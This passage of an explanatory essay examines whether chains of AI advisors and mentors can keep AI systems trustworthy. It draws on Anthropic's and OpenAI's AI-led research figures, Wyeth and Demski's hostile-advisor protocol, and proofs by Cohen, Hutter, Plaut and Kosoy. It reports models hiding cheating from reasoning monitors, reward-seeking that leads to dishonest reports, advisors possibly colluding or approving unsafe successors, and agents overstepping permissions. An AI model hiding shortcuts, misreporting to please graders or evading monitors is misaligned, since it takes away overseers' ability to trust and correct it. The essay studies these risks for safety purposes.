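A grader's mistakes also spread further than a permission reviewer's. A reviewer that misreads the engineer's remark lets one bad action through, but a grader that consistently misreads such remarks trains the same misreading into every copy of the model. A grader that shares the model's blind spots would never correct them.

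### AI-led research

Both companies also use AI to help build the next AI, which is where the long chains in the proposals would start. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out measures of how much of this work AI does and how well people oversee it. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026), up from below 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) gives further details in Chinese. "Led" means roughly that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

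Claude also did much of the measuring. Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude investigated how much AI contributed to them, and a separate Claude model decided the level of automation. People deciding how much more to hand over to AI are already relying partly on an AI's account of how much they have handed over. Outsiders can check only some of that account. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster.

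IT之家 reports that Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and that an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or more than 20,000, before they took effect. Another monitor examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person. This is referral after the event, with two links between the agent and the human. People can read 50 transcripts properly, so approval fatigue should not be a problem, but their oversight is limited by the quality of the automatic selection.

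OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents finish research tasks without help, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports its main estimates. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

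Researchers mostly treat the agents as capable assistants. The researchers set the task, step in when it goes wrong and decide what to do with the result. This is therefore augmentation, with a single link between agent and researcher. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. People still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In the summer, for example, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after a security incident involving its own agents.

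The division of labour is similar outside the research teams. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude could take on more of the decisions about what to do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research. Its choices matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

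On these figures, neither company had handed over its research in Clymer's sense by autumn 2026, though Anthropic went from under 1% to 26% in only six months.

### One AI deep

None of these systems has an AI mentor that answers to a weaker AI mentor. When a permission reviewer refuses too often, the question goes straight to a person. People can therefore compare the reviewer's decisions directly with their own. Anthropic assembled its 52 overstepping actions this way, from actions that employees had refused at the time or that somebody had flagged afterwards. The water engineer could make this comparison for the lower advisor in the chain above her, but not for the upper one.

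The companies brought in reviewers because their users had stopped reading the requests, though they could have understood most of them. So the study of 1,053 testers is good evidence that an AI can do better than an inattentive person on questions an attentive person could answer. A long chain, by contrast, needs AIs to be reliable on questions that no person can answer, and nobody can measure that by counting how often people agree.

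A permission reviewer also does not choose or approve the next reviewer, the way an advisor would under succession. AI-led research comes closer, because current models do some of the work of building their successors, but people at OpenAI still decide which systems to scale up and release. The company says it aims to build an automated researcher that works under human supervision. It said in September that it does not yet know how to get safely from there to AI that fully improves itself and remains aligned.

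## Can a principal safely take advice from a slightly smarter advisor?

In theory, a principal can safely take advice from a slightly smarter advisor if she acts only on advice she can check and knows roughly what the advisor can work out. The second condition is much harder to meet. Both conditions come from Adversarially Robust Augmentation and Distillation, a 2025 proposal by Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science, and Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher. The proposal covers a single link of the kind every chain of mentors needs.

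The proposal starts with a principal whose values people endorse, such as the water engineer. In the augmentation step, developers build an advisor slightly smarter than she is and train it to give advice she can use. She consults it under a protocol, a set of rules for what she may ask and which answers she may act on. Software can apply some of these rules for her. The protocol should guarantee that, on average, the advice doesn't leave her worse off by her own standards. In the distillation step, developers record what she and the advisor do together and train a new AI to imitate the pair. That AI becomes the next principal and gets its own slightly smarter advisor.

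Unlike in iterated amplification, each advisor's extra ability comes from ordinary AI training, which developers limit so that the advisor is only slightly more capable than its principal. The engineer has to work out which advice would be safe to use even if the advisor were hostile, so she never has to decide whether it is trustworthy. Wyeth believes he could safely use advice from a person in a box who is as clever as he is but thinks one and a half times as fast, because checking an idea is easier than inventing it and he could ignore anything he couldn't check.

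One reader objected that a guarantee against harm would need a mathematical description of everything people value. Wyeth replied that the proof should work whatever the principal's values, because it would only show which kinds of advice help her pursue the goals she already has. This seems reasonable, though he acknowledges that most of the mathematics does not exist yet.

### Two gambles

Wyeth and Demski illustrate the idea with two bets. In the first, the principal can take $6 for certain or gamble on ten numbers, each the output of a one-way function, which is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. The gamble picks one of the ten at random and pays $10 if the third digit of its input is 1. As far as she can tell, the third digit of each input has an even chance of being 1, so the gamble is worth $5 on average and she should take the $6.

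Now an advisor reverses some of the numbers for her. She can check each answer herself by running the function forwards and seeing whether the right number comes out. What she should do depends on how many wins the advisor shows her and what it might know about the rest:

| What the advisor shows | What it could know about the rest | Value of the gamble | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | $5 | Take the $6 |
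| Seven wins | Everything | At least $7 | Gamble |
| Five wins | Everything | Possibly only $5 | Take the $6 |
| Five wins | Nothing | $7.50 | Gamble |

With seven verified wins, the gamble pays $10 at least seven times in ten, even if the other three numbers lose. Five wins are not enough, because the advisor may have reversed all ten numbers and shown her only the five winners, which would make the gamble worth $5.

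The last row shows the second gamble. The first five numbers come from a function that is moderately hard to reverse, and the other five from one that even the advisor cannot reverse. The advisor can't be hiding bad news about those five, because it doesn't know what they are. They still have an even chance of winning, so they add $2.50 to the $5 she is sure of.

Wyeth and Demski call this cryptographic pessimism. The principal assumes the worst about any fact the advisor could have computed and kept back, and uses ordinary probabilities for the rest. She could instead estimate how likely the advisor is to be misleading her. If she thought the chance was 50%, five wins would make the first gamble worth $6.25, halfway between $5 and $7.50, and she would take it. But she is poorly equipped to estimate this for an advisor smarter than she is. With pessimism she doesn't need the estimate, but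 she turns down some good bets from honest advisors.

The second gamble also requires somebody other than the advisor to choose the numbers. The function is easy to compute forwards, so an advisor that chose them could pick the inputs first, compute the numbers from them, and know every answer without reversing the function. Who chooses the districts matters for the water supply in the same way. Suppose the advisor shows the engineer that five of ten districts have no lead pipes. If it has records for the other five, it may be leaving them out because they show lead pipes. If nobody has surveyed those five, she can't infer anything about them from the missing records, as long as she chose the ten districts herself.

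### What a weaker advisor can add

In the strictest version of the protocol, the advisor works in a sealed room. The engineer passes in a mathematical statement and the advisor tries to prove or disprove it. A program checks the proof and tells her only whether it is valid. She never reads it, in case the advisor has written it to influence her. The advisor can choose only whether to withhold a proof, so a hundred questions give it a hundred yes-or-no choices. It could still mislead her by withholding certain proofs, so Wyeth would choose the sequence of questions carefully and train the advisor to produce as many usable proofs as it can.

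Very little that an engineer wants to know about old pipes can be stated as a theorem. Wyeth and Demski would like to extend the method to less rigorous arguments, and having several advisors could help with that.

Chains of advisors hardly help when the advice can be rigorously proved safe. If the lower advisor can prove that a certain kind of advice from the upper advisor is safe to follow, the upper advisor could have supplied the same proof along with its advice, and the proof would be equally valid. A chain is therefore useful mainly for things the principal cannot fully check. In those cases the source matters, because a merely persuasive argument is less dangerous from an advisor that is too limited to construct a good deception.

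A weaker advisor could also help her prepare for a stronger one. She could practise using proofs with it, or have it search the protocol's software for security holes. It could prove that a faster proof checker is secure, and she could check that proof with the slower one she already trusts. More ambitiously, it could give her informal arguments for relaxing the rules, or teach her to reason better.

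Advice about the next protocol is especially risky, because a hostile advisor could recommend rules that let a stronger advisor manipulate the principal. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that the advisors would not need to make a deal if they all had the same bad goal. Wyeth thought a shared goal very unlikely because developers would train the advisors separately, but he would still not let an advisor design the next protocol alone.

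### Limiting what the advisor can compute

Wyeth called this his first serious alignment plan in which he had found no critical flaws. He still estimated a 25% chance of catastrophic failure even if people did everything right. The imitation might be unfaithful, the AI imitating the principal might go insane in isolation, or harmful advice might get through. He thought such a failure could well happen while the AI was near human level, when people might still recover.

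He later added a note saying that he doubted the plan would work. One reason is that the second gamble depends on knowing what the advisor cannot compute, and limiting its running time does not establish that. *Paradigms for computation*, another of Wyeth's essays, explains that a language model does an enormous amount of its learning before anyone asks it a question, and can store the results and use them almost instantly. An advisor allowed ten seconds per question can therefore draw on more than ten seconds' worth of thought.

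She could partly fix the problem with the gamble itself by drawing large random numbers after the advisor's training has finished, so that it could not have stored the answers. But the advisor might still know a shortcut for reversing the function that nobody else has found. The fix also doesn't apply to questions about chloramine and lead, because people have written about them for decades and the advisor may have worked out a great deal about them during training.

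Making an advisor only slightly smarter than a person is also hard. Language models are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so Wyeth thought the first advisor might be a person using a language model. In September 2025 he published a simpler plan, *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, which relies on imitating one person faithfully and then running the imitation faster. In it, he wrote that he found it very hard to imagine how anyone could verify that an advisor in a box was no smarter than expected.

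### Imitating somebody who learns

Byrnes also objected to both plans' reliance on imitation. He argued that imitation can capture what a person knows today but not how she would learn over the following months. The engineer might need half a year to understand an unfamiliar kind of corrosion. An AI trained on records of her work would know what she knew when the records ended, and might never make the same progress.

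Byrnes gave the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. If developers stopped it at grandmaster strength and trained a second program on the whole record of its improvement, he is confident that the second program could not reach superhuman strength just by continuing the pattern. AlphaZero improves by changing its weights, the internal numbers that determine what it does, over millions of steps, while the second program's weights stay fixed once its training ends. When Byrnes set out the argument at length in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* in March 2026, one reader suggested that a model could leave itself notes. Byrnes answered that notes on a new subject are little use to anyone who does not yet understand it.

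Wyeth replied that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person would learn too. He thinks imitators face much the same obstacles to continual learning as any other AI, so they should not lag far behind the systems he fears. Byrnes warned that if developers add some other way of learning, the AI is no longer a pure imitation, and the argument that imitation is safe stops applying. For example, an AI that had learned Pac-Man from players who were kind to the ghosts would soon stop being kind if it went on learning from the score. Wyeth proposed using imitation throughout, with better algorithms that imitate people faithfully for longer.

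The safety argument is disputed. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects six arguments that an advanced AI trained to imitate people could cause human extinction. Wyeth relied on its case in the original proposal, but by September he suspected that imitation with very large neural networks was not safe by default.

Byrnes also asked why anyone would need advisors if imitation worked so well, since people could run a million copies of a good researcher at a hundred times human speed. Wyeth answered that an imitation might not stay faithful for a thousand years, that other AIs would be more capable for the same cost, and that people will eventually want to get past human level. Byrnes's objection looks strong against current models. If he is right, the engineer can still use her first advisor, but no successor can take over from her, so the process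 cannot repeat.

### How people and models use advice

No experiment has tested the full protocol. Researchers have studied looser arrangements, in which a person hears an AI's advice and decides whether to follow it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes the aim as telling correct from incorrect advice and acting accordingly, and people are poor at this.

In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. People could consult GPT-3.5, an older model that had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. They were right about 55% of the time before consulting it and 71% afterwards, but would have scored 75% by copying its original answers. Reading its arguments for both sides made people more accurate where it was wrong, but not significantly more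 accurate overall. In a second study, people researched a newer model's answers online and became more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong.

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, people and a model together did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues re-examined its data and found that people may have succeeded partly by answering when they knew the answer and copying the model when they didn't. That strategy works less well as models improve, because there are fewer questions on which people know better.

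Presenting advice more richly may make people agree with it more, whether or not it is correct. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a richer presentation raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 67.8% to 77.4%, but cut the share of incorrect advice they rejected from 43.8% to 35.4%. Expertise helps a little. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about teaching. When the AI suggested a wrong label, 66% of the tutors' answers were also wrong, compared with 75.5% of the online recruits' answers. So keeping the advisor close to the principal's level probably helps, but would not be enough without rules about which advice to use.

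Limiting what the AI may say looks more promising. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check 280 statements on which a fact-checking AI was unsure. People relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Seeing only the evidence it had found helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Using these people's answers for the uncertain statements and the AI's for the rest gave 91.3% accuracy over the full set of 1,918, versus 87.7% for the AI alone. This supports Wyeth and Demski's preference for narrow, checkable advice. But the AI that chose which evidence to show had no reason to mislead anyone, so the experiment did not test the danger in the first gamble.

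*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit on a wider range of tasks. When people saw an AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. The improvement came mainly from adopting the AI's correct suggestions. Splitting questions into parts and giving people the parts on which the AI had low confidence helped with reading comprehension and factual research, but not with detecting deception, which is what a principal with a hostile advisor most needs to do.

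After the first round, the principal would be an AI. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) tested how twelve models respond to answers suggested by tools, users and other sources. On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected wrong answers when asked to check them still adopted those answers 93–100% of the time when they came as suggestions. A protocol for AI principals should therefore have software discard any advice that fails a check before the principal sees it, as in Wyeth and Demski's sealed room.

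A protocol that works for one principal may also fail for the next. Kawada and Kellis found that the same suggestions could help a weaker model and harm a stronger one. Similarly, as people in the fact-checking study got better with practice, the evidence alone stopped helping them, and the AI's opinions made them less accurate. Developers would have to retest the protocol for each new principal, including those too capable for people to assess unaided.

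## Do the proofs about mentored agents hold when the mentor is an AI?

The proofs partly hold when the mentor is an AI. The best-known ones allow the mentor to be an AI, and protection against some disasters can extend up a chain of mentors if every AI in it sees the complete record of events. Guarantees of good performance are harder to extend this way, mostly because an AI mentor that is still learning keeps changing its behaviour. A proof covers every system that meets its assumptions, so developers would not have to rely entirely on retesting each new AI.

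### What Cohen and Hutter prove

Cohen and Hutter measure a plan by its value, which is the total reward it should bring, with later rewards counting for less, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their agent collects its world-models, most probable first, until their combined weight exceeds a threshold β, which was 95% in the chloramine example. It then follows the plan whose worst-case value among those models is highest, which is called a max-min policy.

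The proofs assume that the true world is among the agent's world-models, that the mentor's true policy is among its mentor-models, and that real rewards never fall below some small positive amount. Under those assumptions, with probability 1, the agent's own policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's in the limit, and the probability that the agent asks the mentor falls to zero. Neither result bounds how long this takes, so the agent could need a very long time to match the mentor.

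The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before, such as switching an old district to chloramine before anyone has checked its pipes. With high probability, the agent will not cause such an event unless the mentor has already caused it. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent or even think of it in advance, but a computer must be able to recognise it from the record and the chosen action, within limits on time and memory that the designers set.

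The chance that this protection fails is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the agent's initial weight on a world-model that matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Before the event, this zero-reward model and the true model make the same predictions, so they gain and lose weight together. While the agent keeps the zero-reward model, any plan that begins with the event has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent therefore does something else or, if every alternative is just as bad, asks its mentor. The protection can fail only if misleading evidence lowers the true model's weight so much that the agent drops the zero-reward model, and Doob's martingale inequality limits the probability of that.

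The bound requires extreme caution. If the gloomy model starts with a weight of one in a million and developers will accept a 1% chance of failure, β has to be 99.999999%. With β at 95%, the bound is useless unless the gloomy model starts with more than 5% of the weight. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make every decision for a long initial period, so that the true model gains weight before the agent takes over. The true model's gloomy twin would also gain weight during this period.

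### Putting such an agent in the mentor's place

Cohen and Hutter do not work out what happens when the mentor is another agent of the same kind, so the argument here extends their theorems and is not a published result.

In a chain of mentors, the engineer would mentor the lower advisor, the lower advisor would mentor the middle one, and so on up to the water AI. The safety theorem covers an agent running things with its mentor's help. But as a mentor, the lower advisor would face situations that a more capable AI had created, and the theorem as written does not cover those.

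The proof covers more cases than the theorem states, because its limit on misleading evidence holds no matter who chooses the actions. The lower advisor therefore keeps its protection if it sees everything the AIs above it did and everything that followed, and updates its beliefs accordingly. If all n AIs in the chain do this, and each has at most a chance δ of being the first to cause the event, the chance that any of them does so is at most nδ, even if their failures are related. For the water AI and its three advisors at 1% each, these chances add up to 4%, so there is at least a 96% chance that the event never happens unless the engineer herself chooses it.

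That result is better than one might expect, but seeing everything is a strong requirement. An advisor that gets a short briefing whenever a stronger AI consults it would not meet it, and neither would Anthropic's permission reviewer, which sees only part of each session.

The protection also ends once the event has happened. Suppose the lower advisor mistakenly switches an old district without checking the pipes. Rewards stay high, because lead poisoning takes months to show. The gloomy model predicted zero reward, so every AI watching now has evidence against that model and loses its reason to avoid such switches. The water AI could then repeat the mistake in every old district without breaching its guarantee. A human mentor's mistakes also set precedents, but cities have a fair idea of which mistakes engineers make.

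Performance is harder to pass up the chain. If the middle advisor does at least as well as the lower one, and the lower one does at least as well as the engineer, we can conclude that the middle one does at least as well as the engineer only when both comparisons concern the same situations. The lower advisor learns to match the engineer in situations that its own decisions lead to. The middle advisor's decisions may lead to different situations, where the lower advisor could be worse than the engineer. This time the proof is no more general than the theorem, because it relies on the agent acting on its predictions often enough to find out whether they are right. Someone would have to show separately that the lower advisor's skill holds up in the new situations.

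The performance results also require the lower advisor's actual policy to be among the middle advisor's mentor-models. A simple policy, such as keeping chlorine unless a test fails, is easy to include. The lower advisor's policy is harder, because a mentor-model has to reproduce how it weighs a huge number of world-models, looks for a max-min plan and guesses what the engineer would do. The next advisor up needs a model of the middle advisor, which does all this and also models the lower advisor. The requirement never becomes circular, since no AI has to model itself. The safety proof does not use this assumption, so an advisor that misunderstands its mentor keeps its protection against unprecedented events, though it may ask at the wrong times or perform badly.

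None of this makes an agent behave like its mentor. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which earns twice as much reward as the other. However high β is, the agent ends up choosing the higher-reward action more than half the time, and an observer could eventually tell the agent from the mentor. This is an improvement if the rewards reflect what people want. In a chain, each AI can choose high-reward actions a little more often than its mentor does, so the water AI might come to run the plant quite differently from the engineer without ever doing anything unprecedented.

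### How the questions die out

Each agent asks its mentor less and less, and in a chain these reductions multiply. If three AIs each pass on 1% of the decisions they get, the human sees one in a million.

The water example has four AIs. If the water AI makes a million decisions a day, 10,000 go to the upper advisor, 100 to the middle one and one to the lower one. The engineer gets roughly one question every hundred days. She would have little chance to notice a change in how the chain behaves, and would be badly out of practice when a question arrived.

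Those figures probably exaggerate, because the decisions that move down the chain are the hard ones. A weaker AI that receives only what a stronger one found difficult should be unsure about far more than 1% of it. If every advisor passed on half of what it received, the engineer would get 1,250 questions a day, which is too many. The number that reaches her depends heavily on how unsure the advisors are about one another's hardest questions, which the theorems don't quantify. A city could avoid this dependence by sending the engineer a fixed random sample of the water AI's decisions, whatever the advisors think of them.

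### The chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, measure safety across all of an agent's decisions. They multiply together each decision's chance of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, to get the chance of avoiding it altogether. An agent that is 99.9% safe on each of 1,000 decisions has only a 37% chance of getting through them all without a catastrophe, although its average safety per decision is very high.

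Regret is how much worse the agent does than its mentor. If the agent has a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor would have a 98% chance in the same situations, the agent's regret is three percentage points. Plaut and colleagues want total regret to approach zero as the number of decisions grows, while the agent asks the mentor about a shrinking share of them.

A counterexample proves that no method can guarantee, in general, that an agent avoids catastrophe while asking its mentor about a shrinking share of its decisions. In the counterexample, the possible situations fall into a great many sections, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help in any other. The agent never gets help in most sections and has to guess there. Each wrong guess is only slightly dangerous, but over enough decisions a catastrophe becomes almost certain, even if the mentor would never have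 caused one.

The guarantee becomes possible if we also assume that advice which is good in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one, and that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent then predicts what the mentor would do, and acts on the prediction if it has asked about a similar enough situation before. Otherwise it asks the mentor, and it also asks at random times to keep its predictions accurate.

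Plaut and colleagues extend this to agents that have to earn rewards as well as avoid disaster in their later work on irreversible dynamics. If n numbers describe each situation, both the regret and the number of questions over T decisions grow roughly no faster than T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). With one number, the power is 3/4, so 10,000 times as many decisions would mean at most about 1,000 times as many questions, or a tenth as many questions per decision. With ten numbers, the power is 21/22, and halving the questions per decision could take about four million times as many decisions. Any real water system needs far more than ten numbers. The agent might do much better than these bounds, but they do not guarantee a busy mentor any relief. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

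Both assumptions are harder to satisfy when the mentor is an AI. An AI that changes its advice when somebody rewords the question violates the assumption about similar situations. A policy class broad enough to include a large neural network is likely to be so rich that the bounds become very weak.

Low regret also means only that the agent does nearly as well as the mentor. If the mentor is bound to cause a catastrophe eventually, the agent can cause one too and still have low regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can find a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the application.

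### Adding regrets along a chain

For agents that earn rewards, Plaut and colleagues define regret by comparing two separate runs from the same starting point, one with the mentor in charge throughout and one with the agent. Regrets defined this way add up exactly along a chain. Suppose the engineer's expected score over 10,000 decisions is 9,500, and each of the four AIs has an expected score at most 100 below its own mentor's. The water AI's expected score is then at least 9,100. As before, this goes beyond what they prove, and it requires every AI to face the same environment, with the same rewards, for the same length of time.

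It also requires each mentor's policy to stay fixed, so that the same situation always gets the same answer. That may be roughly true of an experienced engineer, but the lower advisor changes as it learns, so the middle advisor would be trying to learn a policy that keeps changing.

Developers could freeze the lower advisor before anyone uses it as a mentor, but the theorem limits only the regret an agent builds up while it is learning and does not cover its final policy. Developers would therefore have to test how far the frozen advisor falls short of the engineer and add that measured figure to the sum in place of a proved one. The frozen advisor would also still have to send her unfamiliar questions, and since it could no longer learn from her answers, her workload would stop falling.

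The catastrophe version of regret is harder to add up because it compares agent and mentor in the situations the agent meets, which differ from one AI to the next. But one form of the theorem holds even if an opponent chooses the situations, so it would still cover the lower advisor's own decisions in situations that a more capable AI had brought about. Cohen and Hutter's performance result does not cover those decisions.

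### A mentor that only has to be safe

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) requires much less skill of the mentor. The mentor must never take an action that ruins the long-term future, which Kosoy calls entering a trap, and must have a chance greater than some small ε of taking the best long-term action. An engineer who is always safe but finds the best action only one time in fifty would qualify. The agent can still come close to the best possible performance, which may be far better than the engineer's.

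The agent treats anything the mentor might do as safe. It has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the world and the mentor's behaviour. It picks one at random, weighted by probability, and works out the best action if that hypothesis is true. It takes the action only if the mentor might take it under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise it lets the mentor decide and learns from the mentor's choice. It drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a cut-off, because it would otherwise keep asking the mentor about very remote possibilities.

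Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy rather than the mentor. If the agent looks 10,000 times further ahead, her bound on its average regret falls to a tenth, while her bound on the number of handovers grows about tenfold. Both bounds get worse as ε shrinks, so a mentor that rarely finds the best action slows learning.

This is encouraging for chains, because a weaker AI could be a useful mentor to a stronger one just by being safe. But the agent in the theorem does not qualify as a mentor for the next agent. A mentor must never enter a trap, and the agent has a small chance of dropping the true hypothesis and then entering one. A mentor must also choose based only on the current situation, and the agent's choices depend on everything it has learned. So the theorem could cover the link between the engineer and the lower advisor, if the world were simple enough to have a finite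 number of states, but the next link would need a new proof. Extending the proof to a mentor with a tiny chance of making a fatal mistake looks manageable, but extending it to a mentor that learns looks much harder.

### Several mentors, or a prediction of one

The newest version of the pessimistic agent explicitly allows "trusted AI policies" as mentors and can have several at once. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make the agent believe that rewards could be hugely negative, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent has been receiving good rewards, it expects that trying anything new could gain it little and lose it a great deal. It hands over to a mentor when the future rewards it expects are low enough, and also at random times that become less frequent.

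Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent comes to do about as well as its best mentor, and unlike Cohen and Hutter, they show how quickly. Over a million decisions, the agent should do noticeably worse than that mentor on the order of 10,000 times, ignoring constants that could be large. They also prove that the agent's own policy never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has caused it.

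When an agent has several mentors, its performance depends on the best mentor and its safety on the worst. If the city made the lower advisor a second mentor alongside the engineer, the water AI would learn from whichever did better, but a careless act by either would set a precedent. Ebtekar and Cohen leave the problem of agents that create unsafe successors to future work, so their theorems do not yet cover succession.

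Developers might instead train an AI to predict what the engineer would do and use the prediction as a cheaper substitute for her. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* how this can undermine a common safeguard, which penalises an agent during training for straying too far from a trusted policy. They prove that the penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent if it is based on distance from a Bayesian prediction of the trusted policy instead of the policy itself. A predictor with no data on the engineer in some strange situation must assign some probability to her doing something strange there, so the agent can behave strangely and still stay close to the prediction.

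The systems of 2024 were too weak to show exactly this failure, but Cohen and colleagues trained a language model in an experiment that suggested it could plausibly arise in practice. They propose that an agent should avoid anything the trusted person might not do, so that uncertainty about the engineer would make the agent more cautious instead of giving it more freedom.

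## Why might trust hold up along a chain and not leak away?

No published proof covers a whole chain of AI mentors, so people who favour one rely on the bootstrapping argument: if each AI can vouch for a slightly more capable one, trust can reach any level. It works like a mathematical induction, which establishes something for the first case and then shows that every case passes it on to the next. The argument needs five premises:

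1. The first AI in the chain is trustworthy.
2. Every trustworthy AI in the chain can tell whether a slightly more capable one is trustworthy.
3. It reports honestly on what it finds.
4. Small steps are enough to reach the capability people need.
5. There is time to take them.

If the first three premises are true, every AI the chain approves is trustworthy, however many there are. The last two premises determine whether the chain reaches an advisor capable enough to be useful. A sound chain that stopped at the middle advisor would be safe, but nobody in it could judge the chloramine proposal. Some critics object that the argument is circular, but its premises are specific enough to check against evidence.

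### An AI that people can check

One reason to accept premise 1 is that people can choose which AI comes first. They can follow Greenblatt's advice and pick one that is weak enough to check and less likely to scheme. The behaviour of current models is also mildly reassuring. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which studies scheming, doubts that today's misbehaving models are secretly pursuing a lasting goal. He thinks they are mostly chasing high scores, but warns that a model with a lasting goal could behave in exactly the same way.

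The first AI can't be too weak, because it has to judge its successor. Yudkowsky has argued that a person with an IQ of 100 could not build an aligned mind with an IQ of 140 even in a thousand years. If so, the first AI would already have to be clever enough to be dangerous. Greenblatt, in his plan for Redwood Research, guesses that it is harder to get AIs that can safely match top human experts for a month than to get from a month to a decade. If he is right, a chain saves people less work than it seems to, because they would have to do the hardest part before the chain begins.

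### Judging a more capable AI

Premise 2 does not require an AI to be as clever as the successor it checks. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) argues that recognising that a plan would mislead somebody should be much easier than inventing such a plan. Some experimental evidence supports this. Researchers at OpenAI found that GPT-4o could effectively monitor a more capable model, o3-mini, for cheating on coding tasks. GPT-4o did this by reading the reasoning that o3-mini wrote out before answering.

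That method works only while the more capable model mentions its cheating, and a small training run at Google accidentally made a model mention it less. The run penalized shortcuts, meaning tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly, and the penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

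So an AI that relied on reading this model's reasoning would have missed about one shortcut in nine at first and more than one in three later, while the model appeared to be improving. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

This was a single small run that did not contribute to any released model. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite it in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. In a chain, every AI that trains a successor would have to follow the same rule. The rule is tempting to break, because an AI that finds its successor thinking about cheating wants to get rid of that thinking.

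### Honest reports

The middle advisor may judge the upper one correctly and still misreport what it found. Christiano is optimistic about honesty because it does not require a detailed understanding of human values. An AI that tries to do what the engineer currently wants only has to know that she does not want anyone to lie to her. More capable AIs should be better at predicting this.

Training may instead teach an AI to please whoever is scoring it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They asked a model for a random odd number, and it answered 4 when a stray piece of text suggested that a grader would reward even numbers.

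To measure reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues train two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy reads that graders reward a certain coding style and that another group, such as users, prefers the opposite style. The other copy reads the reverse. If the model is mainly reward-seeking, the first copy will use the style more often than the second. The grader gap is the difference between the two rates, in percentage points. To check the method, they tried it on a model that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward. Its gap was 86 points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

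They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed small.

The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without that tool. In another, it would suffer for refusing to falsify reports to a regulator. Before these tests, one copy read that graders reward finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders demand honesty, and the other read the opposite. What the copies read had little effect on the early version of o3 but a large effect on the late one.

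A middle advisor with the late version's habits would report honestly on the upper advisor as long as it believed that honesty earned reward. If it came to believe that approving a successor on schedule earned more, it might approve a bad one. Testing its honesty beforehand might not reveal this, because it could guess that the test rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues warn that in such cases good scores no longer separate aligned models from those that will behave badly elsewhere. Training against the bad behaviour may only teach the model more about what graders reward.

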